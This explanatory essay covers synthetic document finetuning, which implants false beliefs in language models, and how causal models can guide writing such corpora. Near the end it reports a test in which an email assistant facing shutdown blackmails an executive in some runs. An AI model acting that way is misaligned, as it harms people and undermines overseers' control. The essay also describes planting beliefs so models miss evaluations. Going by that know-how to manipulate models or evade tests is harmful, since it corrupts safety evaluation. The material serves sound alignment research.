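# Planning counterfactual training corpora with causal models of the world

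## Implanting a false belief by training on synthetic documents

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers can later train the model on further text, which is called finetuning, and the model then tends to absorb whatever the new text presents as fact, true or not. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) deliberately uses this tendency. A researcher chooses a false statement, called the target fact, and has a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports from a world in which the statement is true. The researcher then trains the model on these documents as if they were more pretraining data.

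An implanted belief is a disposition, produced by training, to answer, reason and act as though the target fact were true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" in the same loose sense, for behaviour consistent with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

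Safety researchers have several uses for false beliefs. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that notices such a test may behave well only while it lasts, so evaluators may want the model to believe it is not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) give this as a main reason for their work in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* Researchers also build models with known properties, called model organisms, to study how misbehaviour arises or to find out whether an auditor can detect it. False beliefs can also help create honeypots, which are situations that tempt a misaligned model into revealing its misalignment. For example, the model might believe that human reviewers always skip code below a certain comment. Developers can also replace hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a poison, with plausible falsehoods, so that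 someone who gets past the model's safeguards receives instructions that do not work.

Most of these uses need a model that does more than repeat one sentence. If a model gives a false recipe for a poison but still describes the true ingredients when someone asks about them separately, a patient user can work out the real recipe. Wang and colleagues list this kind of cross-checking as an open question. They also advise caution about using SDF outside research. Current models, when asked, often express discomfort about learning false things, and models that come to expect such treatment may stop trusting what people tell them. They suggest that a developer who applies SDF to a widely used model should tell the model so, though not necessarily which facts are false.

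### From a universe context to a corpus

SDF is a form of knowledge editing, which changes what a model states as fact. Some other knowledge editing methods alter selected weights directly and work on short associations. The editor specifies a subject and replaces one object with another, for example changing 350°F to 450°F in "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F". SDF instead starts from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the target fact holds.

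*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) includes a complete example, in which the target fact is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that line up with Fibonacci ratios. The universe context consists of six paragraphs of invented details. It names a discoverer and a year (2018), offers a psychological mechanism, and reports an analysis of 14 million retail trades in which orders cluster at the predicted levels. A neuroscientist finds matching activity in brain scans, a Swiss hedge fund improves its predictions by 23% after adopting the theory, and economists revise their view of market efficiency. Some of these details are evidence for the target fact, and others, such as the hedge fund's success, describe what would follow if it were true.

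A language model produces the corpus from the universe context in stages. Wang and colleagues first have it extract key facts that summarise the belief. The model then lists types of document in which each fact might naturally appear online, and expands each type into more specific ideas. For a key fact about oven temperature, one type might be a handout from a cooking school, and one idea might be a sheet that explains oven settings to first-year apprentices. The model writes several full documents for every idea, then criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and to remove anything that conflicts with the universe context.

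A correction that Wang and colleagues added in June 2025 shows how important the universe context is. They had first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief. They then found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, rewriting strengthened belief only modestly.

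Training itself is routine. Wang and colleagues mainly trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, usually for a single pass over about 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded it from the training objective so the model would not learn to produce it. Without these two measures, the trained model brought up the implanted subject too often when answering unrelated questions.

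A typical synthetic document is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a corpus is roughly 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing one at about $80 per target fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model. The larger inconvenience is that every new set of facts needs a new corpus and a new training run. Sutradhar and Roger try to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its own fact. They want the model to treat any fact later placed in that position as existing knowledge. A language model generated their roughly ten thousand false facts, which cover 31 subject areas and each have their own universe context. At that scale, nobody can read every universe context closely to see what it leaves out.

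### Four classes of target fact

The difficulty of implanting a fact depends heavily on how plausible it is to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues sort their facts into four classes, two of them defined by the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example of a target fact | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | The uprising against the Assad regime in Syria in December 2024 failed within days | Nothing in the training data |
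| Before the knowledge cutoff | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf, a breakaway tour | News reports, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, where the true law has the square | Basic science |

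Wang and colleagues used three classes of facts, and a later set added a fourth class for subtle facts. The later set has 24 facts, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other three classes. SDF implants facts from those three classes more reliably than egregious ones.

The classes measure plausibility, but a corpus writer also has to consider reach, meaning how much of what the model already knows would have to be different if the target fact were true. The documents must change those things too. Less plausible facts often have greater reach, but not always. The consequences of a failed Syrian uprising would fall almost entirely after the cutoff, so the model has learned little that conflicts with them, whereas a different law of gravity would change the tides, the orbits of satellites and a good part of every physics textbook. Another of the egregious facts, that honeybees defending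 their colony can fly faster than 80 miles an hour, is absurd but would change little outside the study of insects. A perfectly plausible election result could alter years of later legislation.

### Cakes at 450°F

One of the egregious facts is a convenient example because its consequences are easy to follow without expertise. Recipes for ordinary cakes commonly call for an oven at 350°F (about 177°C). In the false version, professional bakers recommend 450°F (about 232°C). In the full version that Slocum and colleagues implant, the bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, but the temperature alone is enough to show the problem.

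Many other things in kitchens depend on how hot the oven is. Slocum and colleagues use several of them to test how far a trained model's belief in the new temperature extends. Without mentioning the recommended temperature, they ask the model to write control software for a smart oven or set out safety rules for a commercial bakery. They introduce their work with another question, which asks the model to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that really takes 450°F as normal should give a different estimate.

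The writing model can miss such consequences too. In one variant of the recipe, Slocum and colleagues train on synthetic conversations instead of documents. In one sample they print, an assistant advises someone planning a course for apprentice bakers. The assistant insists on 450°F and promises "rapid, even rising within 45 minutes". Many ordinary cakes need 30 to 45 minutes at 350°F, so the sample raises the temperature by a hundred degrees but leaves the baking time about the same. Anyone who has used an oven would expect the cake to burn, and a model could predict the same from what it learned about baking in pretraining.

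A causal graph is a way of keeping track of such dependencies. It consists of variables, which are things that could have been otherwise, and arrows, each running from a cause to something that the cause directly affects. "Directly" means without passing through another variable in the same graph. A small graph for the cake example, with each cause on the left and its direct effects on the right, looks like this:

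```
batter chemistry         -->  recommended temperature, baking time, burnt cakes
recommended temperature  -->  baking time, burnt cakes, oven wear, cookbooks
baking time              -->  burnt cakes
```

Here "recommended temperature" means the setting that bakers accept as standard and use. It depends on batter chemistry, since sugar, fat, egg and flour brown and set at particular temperatures. A hotter oven scorches the crust faster, but it also leads bakers to take the cake out earlier, which makes burning less likely. Cookbooks print the standard setting and affect nothing else in this diagram. This is simplified, because home bakers learn from cookbooks, and another author might reasonably add a variable for what people do at home.

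To use the graph, a writer starts at the variable that the target fact changes and follows the arrows forward. The arrows from the recommended temperature lead to baking time, burnt cakes, oven wear and cookbooks. Each of these may need to change, and following the first arrow would have led the writer to check the 45 minutes in the sample conversation. Things that no arrow reaches, such as the price of eggs, can stay as they are, provided the graph isn't missing an arrow to them. The graph shows that baking time depends on temperature, but it contains no numbers, so the writer still has to work out how many minutes a cake needs at 450°F.

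Batter chemistry is harder because it is one of the causes of the recommended temperature rather than an effect of it. A writer could leave the chemistry unchanged and suppose that bakers adopted a hotter setting, in which case cakes would often burn unless they came out of the oven much sooner. Or the writer could suppose that batter behaves differently, so that 450°F is the right temperature and the cakes turn out well. The two worlds would have different cookbooks and different complaints from customers. The sample conversation seems closer to the second, since it attributes "precise molecular interactions in batter" to the heat, but it doesn't explain how those interactions would affect other foods made of flour and eggs.

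The people who write a universe context settle such matters by judgement. Slocum and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for writing a long description. They ask whether, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year would have a different length or some mechanism would preserve it. The universe context can specify an answer, which every document can then repeat. But the recipe has no step for listing the questions that the universe context should answer. The rewriting stage compares documents with the universe context, so it cannot catch a consequence that the universe context omits. Either none of the 40,000 documents mention that consequence, and nothing in them contradicts what the model already knew about it, or each document that mentions it contains a different improvised answer. A writer might be able to draw the causal graph around the target fact first and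 use it to work out what the universe context must contain.

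## What an implanted belief has to survive

Whether such planning is worth doing depends on which consistency checks the implanted belief has to survive. A consistency check is any question, task, argument or internal measurement that could expose a conflict between the target fact and the model's other beliefs. An implanted belief survives a check if the model stands by it about as often as it stands by comparable true facts under the same check. The model stands by the belief when its response, or its internal state if the check measures that, fits the world of the universe context and not the real world.

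The second condition matters because models give up true beliefs too. If a model drops a correct date after a user insists twice that it is wrong, then dropping an implanted date under the same pressure isn't evidence that the training worked badly. The definition also ties survival to a particular check. A belief can survive one check and fail another, so anyone who says that a belief "survives consistency checks" has to say which ones.

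### Four kinds of consistency

Before any training, a writer can check whether the documents in the corpus are consistent with each other. If the baking time for a cake at 450°F is 45 minutes in one document and 20 in another, no single answer fits both.

Consistency with the model's other knowledge is harder to examine, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Outright contradiction is also rare. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests "downstream beliefs", which an implanted fact makes more likely but does not imply. For example, hotter baking makes it more likely that ovens wear out early, but manufacturers might have built sturdier ovens in response. A model can therefore believe in baking at 450°F and in long-lived ovens without contradicting itself, so a tester needs many such questions to learn much from the answers. The post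 uses 20 statements for each of its three false facts.

Consistency under argument is whether an implanted belief holds up when someone looks for contradictions with the model's other beliefs. A model can hold two incompatible beliefs as long as no question involves both. An opponent in a debate will deliberately raise both, and the model might do so itself if it reasons for long enough.

Consistency with outside evidence depends on text that the model receives after training, such as a search result or a document that a user pastes in. The corpus writer cannot control this text, however carefully the training documents fit together.

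### Seven tests, with a cake

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth by asking whether the model uses the implanted fact in related tasks (generality), holds on to it under scrutiny (robustness), and represents it internally as it represents true statements. The table lists their main behavioural tests. The cake examples for the distrust instruction, the critique and the debate apply their general designs to the recipe, and the other four examples are their own. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation.

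| Test | What the model has to do | With the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Complete a job in which the fact matters indirectly | Write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a recipe |
| Causal implication | Answer a question about a direct consequence, without any mention of the fact | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety |
| Fermi estimate | Roughly calculate a quantity that the fact would change | Estimate maintenance budgets, which depend on how long ovens last |
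| Instruction to distrust training | Answer from common sense after a system prompt warns of recent finetuning on something false | Say how hot the oven should be |
| Critique | Find what is false in a passage that takes the fact for granted | Review advice to bake at 450°F |
| Debate | Defend an answer over four turns while a second model points out contradictions | Reply to the objection that the crust would burn before the centre set |
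| Longer reasoning | Think for longer, with instructions to question its own knowledge | Weigh 350°F against 450°F before answering |

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, receives descriptions of the false world and the true world and classifies each answer by which one it fits. The researchers discard ambiguous answers.

For Fermi estimates, the judge counts an answer towards the false world only if it contains specific false details, such as the 450°F setting. A higher maintenance budget is not enough. This rule keeps the judge from mistaking an ordinary guess for belief, but the score then measures only whether the model mentions the false details, not whether its estimate changes by a sensible amount.

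A model can mention an implanted fact without its answer changing much, as an example about the false fact that traders follow Fibonacci ratios suggests. Models were asked how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. Such programmes would presumably be more popular if the fact were true. The SDF model estimates $66 million, which includes some research income. A model that has the false fact only in its system prompt mentions the Fibonacci effect and estimates $23 million. A third model, whose weights the researchers edited directly, ignores the effect and estimates $23.4 million. One answer from each model proves very little, but the second and third models gave nearly the same estimate even though only the second cited the fact. A tester who wants to know whether a change has propagated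 through a causal graph would need to compare the estimates themselves over many samples.

### Which beliefs held

In the main experiments, the researchers implanted the 24 facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective. They edited weights with AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave unrelated knowledge alone. AlphaEdit works only on short associations, so they broke each universe context into single-sentence claims and edited those.

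Prompting and SDF both did well on the three tests of generality, except that egregious facts often failed to carry over into downstream tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one detail of the story without connecting it to the rest.

The scores for events after the knowledge cutoff need careful interpretation. The researchers picked real events that were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version, in which nothing much happened, was more likely given the model's training data, and the untrained model often favoured it already. The scores also leave out refusals. When asked openly about these events, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time.

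Beliefs implanted by SDF held up better under pressure than beliefs implanted by prompting. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, when in fact 59% voted against it. After the warning about false finetuning, the prompted model said that the amendment had failed. The SDF model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48% and that a six-week abortion ban had followed. Across the 24 implanted facts, the warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models and a good deal in prompted ones. SDF models also tended to hold their position in debate, and sometimes tried to convert their opponent.

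The debate may be a weaker test than it sounds. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues print, the opponent argues that such a narrow margin could hardly have had legal effects so quickly, and that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" fits badly with a six-week ban. Both objections concern the story's internal logic, and the opponent never raises outside facts, such as whether clinics in Kansas stayed open.

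In a separate test that does use outside facts, the researchers looked for facts in the model's knowledge that conflict with the implanted belief, and confronted the model with them. SDF models mostly kept the belief, often by answering that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to let both claims stand. Such a belief has survived by the definition above, but the answer doesn't explain how both claims could be true. Documents that explained the apparent conflict in advance would give the model a better answer.

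Implanted beliefs in egregious facts were the least robust, especially in the critique test, which asked the model to find the error in a passage. The test substantially lowered belief in egregious facts but had much less effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model found somewhat more errors when the researchers told it that a different model had written the passage. Egregious facts also did badly when the model read the true and false universe contexts side by side and had to choose between them.

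To test longer reasoning, the researchers implanted six facts, including the cake recipe, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to think before it answers. They tried to make it think longer by asking for up to 30 steps, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for anything from five seconds to a working day of simulated thought, and by forcing exact lengths of reasoning. None of these methods consistently weakened its belief in the implanted facts. In one answer about cakes, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious facts and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

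This is encouraging for anyone who wants durable beliefs, but the reasoning was short. After about 1,200 tokens, little more than the length of two synthetic documents, the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training gives models no reason to question what they firmly believe, and that future training might give them one.

### When a search contradicts the belief

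Outside evidence weakened the implanted belief far more than argument did. The researchers set up a fictional agent, a model that can use tools, and wrote the beginning of an answer in which it searches the web. The search returned the complete true universe context, and belief in the implanted fact fell substantially.

They then ran the opposite experiment, in which the untrained model's search returned the false universe context. For most types of fact, the untrained model moved towards the falsehood about as far as the trained model had moved towards the truth. So the first result does not show that SDF beliefs are unusually fragile. Models defer to authoritative text in their context, whether it is true or false. The second condition of the definition matters here, because the implanted belief gave way about as readily as a real one.

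The source of the text also made a difference. The same universe context had the least effect as a system prompt and the most as a search result. When a user presented it, the effect was in between, and it was larger the more authoritative the user sounded.

In practice, the belief is still lost. A model that can search the live web can find ordinary recipes in seconds, and even a well-planned corpus can't change those. Slocum and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys a model with implanted beliefs would have to keep detailed contradictory evidence away from it. That is feasible in a closed test environment, and it is also easier when little has been written about the fact.

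### Truth probes

A model might talk and act as if an implanted fact were true while representing it as false. Researchers check for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe uses one direction in activation space to separate two classes, here true and false statements.

Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe, a classifier, on 200 statements that correctly or incorrectly assign a real-world entity to a category, such as classing a Colombian airline as a company or as a plant. They applied the probe to statements about the implanted facts, and counted training as successful if it labelled the false version true and the true version false. SDF achieved this for most facts, apart from the most egregious. But prompting did too, and prompted beliefs collapse under scrutiny, so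 passing the standard probe is fairly weak evidence that a belief is deep.

The adversarial probe is stricter because it trains on implanted facts. The researchers used the same document pipeline to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 facts they had not implanted, for a total of 60 topics. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. If the probe fails on a false fact, no single direction that tracks truth on the other topics also identifies that fact as false.

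The probe distinguished most of the false facts from real knowledge. It failed only on those about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. In a variant without the implanted true facts, the probe could also use general traces of synthetic text, and it caught more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, though still not all of them.

The probe may have caught some facts that the model believes, because a probe can use any difference between false and true facts, including differences unrelated to belief. When the researchers broke their probe down into more interpretable components, some responded to false claims or conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly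 have detected that the model learned these facts from articles that presented them as surprising. The implanted true facts control for some of this, since they came from the same pipeline, but the model that wrote the documents probably called true facts astonishing less often.

A failed probe doesn't prove belief either. A linear probe tests only for a fairly simple kind of difference, and this one read a single layer of the network. The model had also never learned the true version of events after the cutoff, so there may have been little for any probe to find.

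### Facts placed in the prompt

All of these results come from models trained on documents about specific facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead train a single model that takes its false fact from a tag in the system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They measure the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. A response that begins "the provided facts state" counts as a failure.

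On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These figures are inflated because the same generator produced the test and training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. The model came close to a model trained with ordinary SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than the SDF model did.

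It was also weaker under push-back. In this test, a user asks whether a claim is accurate, then asks the model to reconsider, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model passes only if it endorses the false fact at the start and after both objections. The original model passed in 0.6% of conversations and the trained one in 47%, a large improvement that still falls short of models trained on the single fact in question.

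Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the push-back figure to 55% but made the belief rate harder to interpret, because the reward was almost the same as the belief measure. They warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. The gap between acting on a fact and doing so without citing the prompt can be large. Before reinforcement learning, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

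They used a Jacobian lens to get a measure that the reward did not target directly. It translates a model's internal state, partway through its computation, into the words that state makes more likely later on. They counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so by this measure it hardly distinguished the two.

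Some of their other results make this less conclusive. Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may therefore have become generally less inclined to register falsity in its prompt, rather than coming to believe a particular claim. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts the model would defend under push-back. A moderate relation appeared only afterwards (rank correlation −0.37).

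### The model that rejects its own law of gravity

A good test of the definition is an SDF model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model uses this inverse cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affects its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, a question several steps removed from the formula. Yet when the researchers ask the model to critique a text that states the law, it correctly identifies the law as false.

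Under the definition, the belief survives open questions and some distant consequences but fails the critique. That can be an adequate description, since a disposition can depend on circumstances, but a corpus writer also needs to know why the belief fails. There are at least two possible explanations, and the published results don't distinguish between them. The model may recall the real formula, which appears in an enormous number of texts, when told to look for errors. Or it may detect a conflict between the false law and the rest of the world. Under an inverse cube law, a planet in a nearly circular orbit would drift into its star or away from it, so documents that leave the solar system unchanged contain a contradiction that a good physicist could find. A causal graph would do little about the first problem, but it would help with the second by showing that orbits need attention.

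The critique is also a leading question, because the model is told that the text contains something false. Given that instruction, a model might pick the most doubtful-looking claim even if it would normally accept all of them. To apply the definition's second condition, one would give the same model the same instruction with a passage stating a true but surprising piece of physics, and count how often it rejected the true claim. Without that comparison, the failure is good evidence that the belief is weak, but it doesn't show how weak the belief is.

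### Belief or compliance

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still argue that the models believe nothing false and may have only learned to say what their trainers want to hear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard to rule out. We usually infer people's beliefs from their actions and their wants. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we know neither the wants nor the beliefs of a language model. If a model recommends 450°F, it may believe the figure and want to be accurate, or it may disbelieve it and want to go along with its training. Models also readily role-play when given a description of a situation. Smith and colleagues conclude that SDF does not avoid this difficulty, so researchers have to check each implanted belief as they would any other.

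The best way to distinguish belief from pretence is to find situations in which they lead to different behaviour. Slocum and colleagues instructed an untrained model to pretend that the false universe context was true. It did well on direct questions, so those questions alone can't distinguish the two. When they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, its agreement with the false fact dropped sharply, unlike that of the SDF models. They then devised situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model. This comparison assumes that a model will drop a role to prevent harm, which is plausible for models trained to be harmless but not guaranteed.

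The sceptic could answer that SDF produces a reflex instead of a pretence. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, and an appeal to its better judgement might have no effect. Robustness alone therefore cannot distinguish a belief from a reflex. Testing for generality helps, because a reflex of saying "450" when asked about cakes gives a model no reason to change its advice on bakery safety. The two kinds of test address different objections, so the case for belief is strongest where a model passes both, as SDF models often do for plausible facts.

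Whether a model that passed every test would believe the implanted fact depends on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. On that view, such a model would believe the fact, and the gravity model partly believes its law. Some philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents its content. They would give more weight to the probes, whose evidence for belief is so far clearest for the facts that were easiest to implant.

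The dispute over whether a model believes an implanted claim or only goes along with it matters more for some uses than for others. Going along with a false recipe for a poison is enough if no user can persuade the model to stop, but a model that only goes along with the claim that nobody is testing it may behave well because it still recognises the test. Sutradhar and Roger tried their method in a scenario where an email assistant learns it will be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Their 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when the tag described the deployment as real, and in 13 of 120 without that fact, which is not a clear difference. The model had rarely voiced suspicion of a test to begin with, so the fact had little to correct. For facts about a model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger claim only to have measured behaviour.

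## Three ways to suppose that a fact is different

Many consistency checks amount to asking what else would be true if the target fact were true. A corpus writer has to answer that question before the model does, but it is ambiguous. Suppose a traveller finds a foreign cookbook that recommends baking cakes at 450°F. She might expect good cakes, because the cooks who wrote it presumably chose a temperature that suits their batter. If she instead imagines turning her own oven up to 450°F, she should expect burnt cakes. Her predictions differ for the same temperature because only the cookbook's recommendation is evidence about the batter.

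English marks the difference with verb forms. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first, we add its supposition to everything else we know, including that somebody shot Kennedy. To judge the second, we imagine history running again from before the shooting, with Oswald not firing, so we can no longer assume that Kennedy is killed. Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a kind of model that gives exact answers to both sorts of question.

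### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a causal graph, an equation for each variable in it, and a probability distribution over background factors that the graph leaves unexplained. In the formal definition that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, take over from Pearl, a causal model M = (U, V, F) has three parts. V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. U is a set of exogenous variables, the background factors, whose values come from outside. F contains one function for each endogenous variable:

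```
V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)
```

PA_i denotes the parents of V_i, which are the endogenous variables with arrows into it, and U_i denotes the background factors that directly affect V_i. If the arrows form no loops, any complete setting u of the background factors determines the value of every endogenous variable. A distribution P(U) over those settings therefore gives every endogenous variable a probability distribution.

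The symbol := means that the right-hand side produces the left. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains the need for it with a disease and its symptom. If the symptom y depends on the severity x of the disease and on other factors u, we can write y = βx + u. Algebra lets us rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom caused the disease. Only the direction of the arrow in the causal graph, from x to y, rules that out. Pearl also points out that the strong claims in a causal graph are the missing arrows, because a missing arrow means there is no effect, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size.

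The cake example uses three variables to describe many hypothetical baking traditions, each with its own batter and standard oven setting. H indicates whether the batter tolerates a hot oven, T is the recommended temperature, and B indicates whether a cake burns. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out baking time to keep the arithmetic short.

```
H := 1     if U_H < 0.05;  otherwise 0
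T := 450   if H = 1 and U_T < 0.90, or if H = 0 and U_T < 0.02;  otherwise 350
B := 1     (at T = 450) if H = 1 and U_B < 0.10, or if H = 0 and U_B < 0.90
```

The three background factors are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. So 5% of traditions have heat-tolerant batter. Of these, 90% recommend 450°F, compared with 2% of the others. At 450°F, a cake burns with probability 0.1 if its batter tolerates heat and 0.9 if it doesn't. A complete model would also need a burn rate for 350°F, but none of the calculations below use it. U_T covers every influence on bakers' choice of temperature other than the batter, such as the price of fuel, a fashion or a misprint.

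### One model, three answers

Someone who learns that a tradition recommends 450°F also learns something about its batter. Of all traditions, 4.5% have tolerant batter and recommend 450°F (0.05 × 0.9), while 1.9% recommend it despite having sensitive batter (0.95 × 0.02). The probability of tolerant batter therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.045/0.064, or about 0.70. The probability that a cake burns is then 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.9, or about 0.34. This is conditioning, written P(B=1 | T=450), and it involves inferring against the arrow, from the recommendation back to its cause. The traveller reasons this way about the foreign cookbook.

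An intervention sets the temperature from outside. Pearl represents it by replacing the equation for T with T := 450 and leaving every other equation alone. It is as if a government ordered every tradition to recommend 450°F. The order is no evidence about anybody's batter, so the probability of tolerant batter stays at 0.05. The probability of burning under do(T=450) is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86.

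Both calculations start from a tradition picked at random. A corpus writer starts from the real world and knows a good deal about it, including that its bakers recommend 350°F. For such cases Pearl defines the counterfactual Y_x(u), the value that Y would have had in situation u if X had been x. When we don't know u exactly, we can compute the probability of a counterfactual in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use the evidence about the real world to update the probabilities of the background factors.
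2. *Action*: replace the equation for the variable in question with the supposed value.
3. *Prediction*: compute everything else from the altered model.

For the cake, the evidence is that the bakers recommend 350°F. Of all traditions, 93.6% recommend 350°F and only 0.5% both recommend it and have tolerant batter, so abduction lowers the probability of tolerant batter to about 0.005. The action step then sets T to 450, and prediction gives a probability of burning of about 0.90. This is higher than 0.86 because bakers who recommend 350°F are less likely than average to have tolerant batter, and the batter stays the same in the imagined world.

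Counterfactuals require more from a model than interventions do. A clinical trial can show how many patients recover with and without a drug but, as Pearl notes, not how many of the treated patients would have recovered anyway, because nobody can test the same patient both ways. Similarly, if a particular cake came out well at 350°F, whether that makes it more likely to survive 450°F depends on how U_B enters the equation at each temperature, which a table of burn rates can't show. A writer can ignore this when it's enough to know that most cakes would burn, but deciding what would have become of a particular person or company in the changed world requires an assumption of this kind, which the writer may make without noticing.

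### Where the probability goes

The difference between conditioning and intervention is clearer if we track how probability moves between possible worlds, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Supposing that T is 450 rules out every world in which T is 350, so the probability of those worlds must be reassigned. Conditioning pools that probability and divides it among the remaining worlds in proportion to the probability they already had. Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced, moves the probability of each excluded world separately to the remaining worlds most similar to it.

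Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, proves that an intervention is a special case of imaging. The two agree if worlds with the same history up to the action count as equally similar, and if equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to what they had before. For the cake, "the same history" means the same batter:

| Batter and recommendation | Before | After conditioning on 450°F | After imaging on 450°F |
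|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, 450°F | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Sensitive, 450°F | 0.019 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Tolerant, 350°F | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive, 350°F | 0.931 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the probability starts in the bottom row, which describes real kitchens. Conditioning moves about 70% of it to worlds with a different batter, whereas imaging moves all of it to worlds with the same batter and a different recommendation.

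The table also shows why a writer shouldn't copy the figure of 0.34 into the documents. It is an average over two kinds of tradition, one where 10% of cakes burn at 450°F and one where 90% do. The model has no tradition where a third of them burn. A corpus describes one world, so its author has to decide what the batter is like before deciding how many cakes burn.

### A recommendation that ruins cakes

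If the author takes the intervention literally, every cookbook in the resulting world recommends 450°F and about nine cakes in ten burn. The documents could report this faithfully, with customer complaints and advice on scraping off the crust. Every detail would follow from do(T=450), but a sceptical reader would still ask why bakers keep recommending a temperature that ruins their cakes. The altered model contains no explanation, because the intervention deleted the equation that provided it.

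The model also has no arrow from burnt cakes back to the recommendation, since that would form a loop. A writer could add one by dating the variables, so that this year's burnt cakes affect next year's recommendation. In that larger model, a single intervention would wear off as bakers saw the results, so keeping the target fact true would take a new intervention every year.

Whether anyone notices the gap depends on what they ask. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people tended to revise the past when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but most left it unchanged when asked about the event's effects. A question about how long ovens last concerns effects, but an opponent in a debate, or a model looking for the error in a passage, is likely to ask about causes. If language models resemble people here, documents based on a pure intervention would do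 better on questions about causal implications than under critique. This is only a guess, because the experiments were on people.

To answer the sceptical reader, the author has to choose a point of divergence, the place in the causal history where the imagined world first differs from the real one. It could be the recommendation itself, the batter, or something earlier, such as the wheat that farmers grew. Historians face the same choice when they imagine a different past, and many follow a "minimal rewrite rule", under which they change as little as possible to create the conditions for the imagined event.

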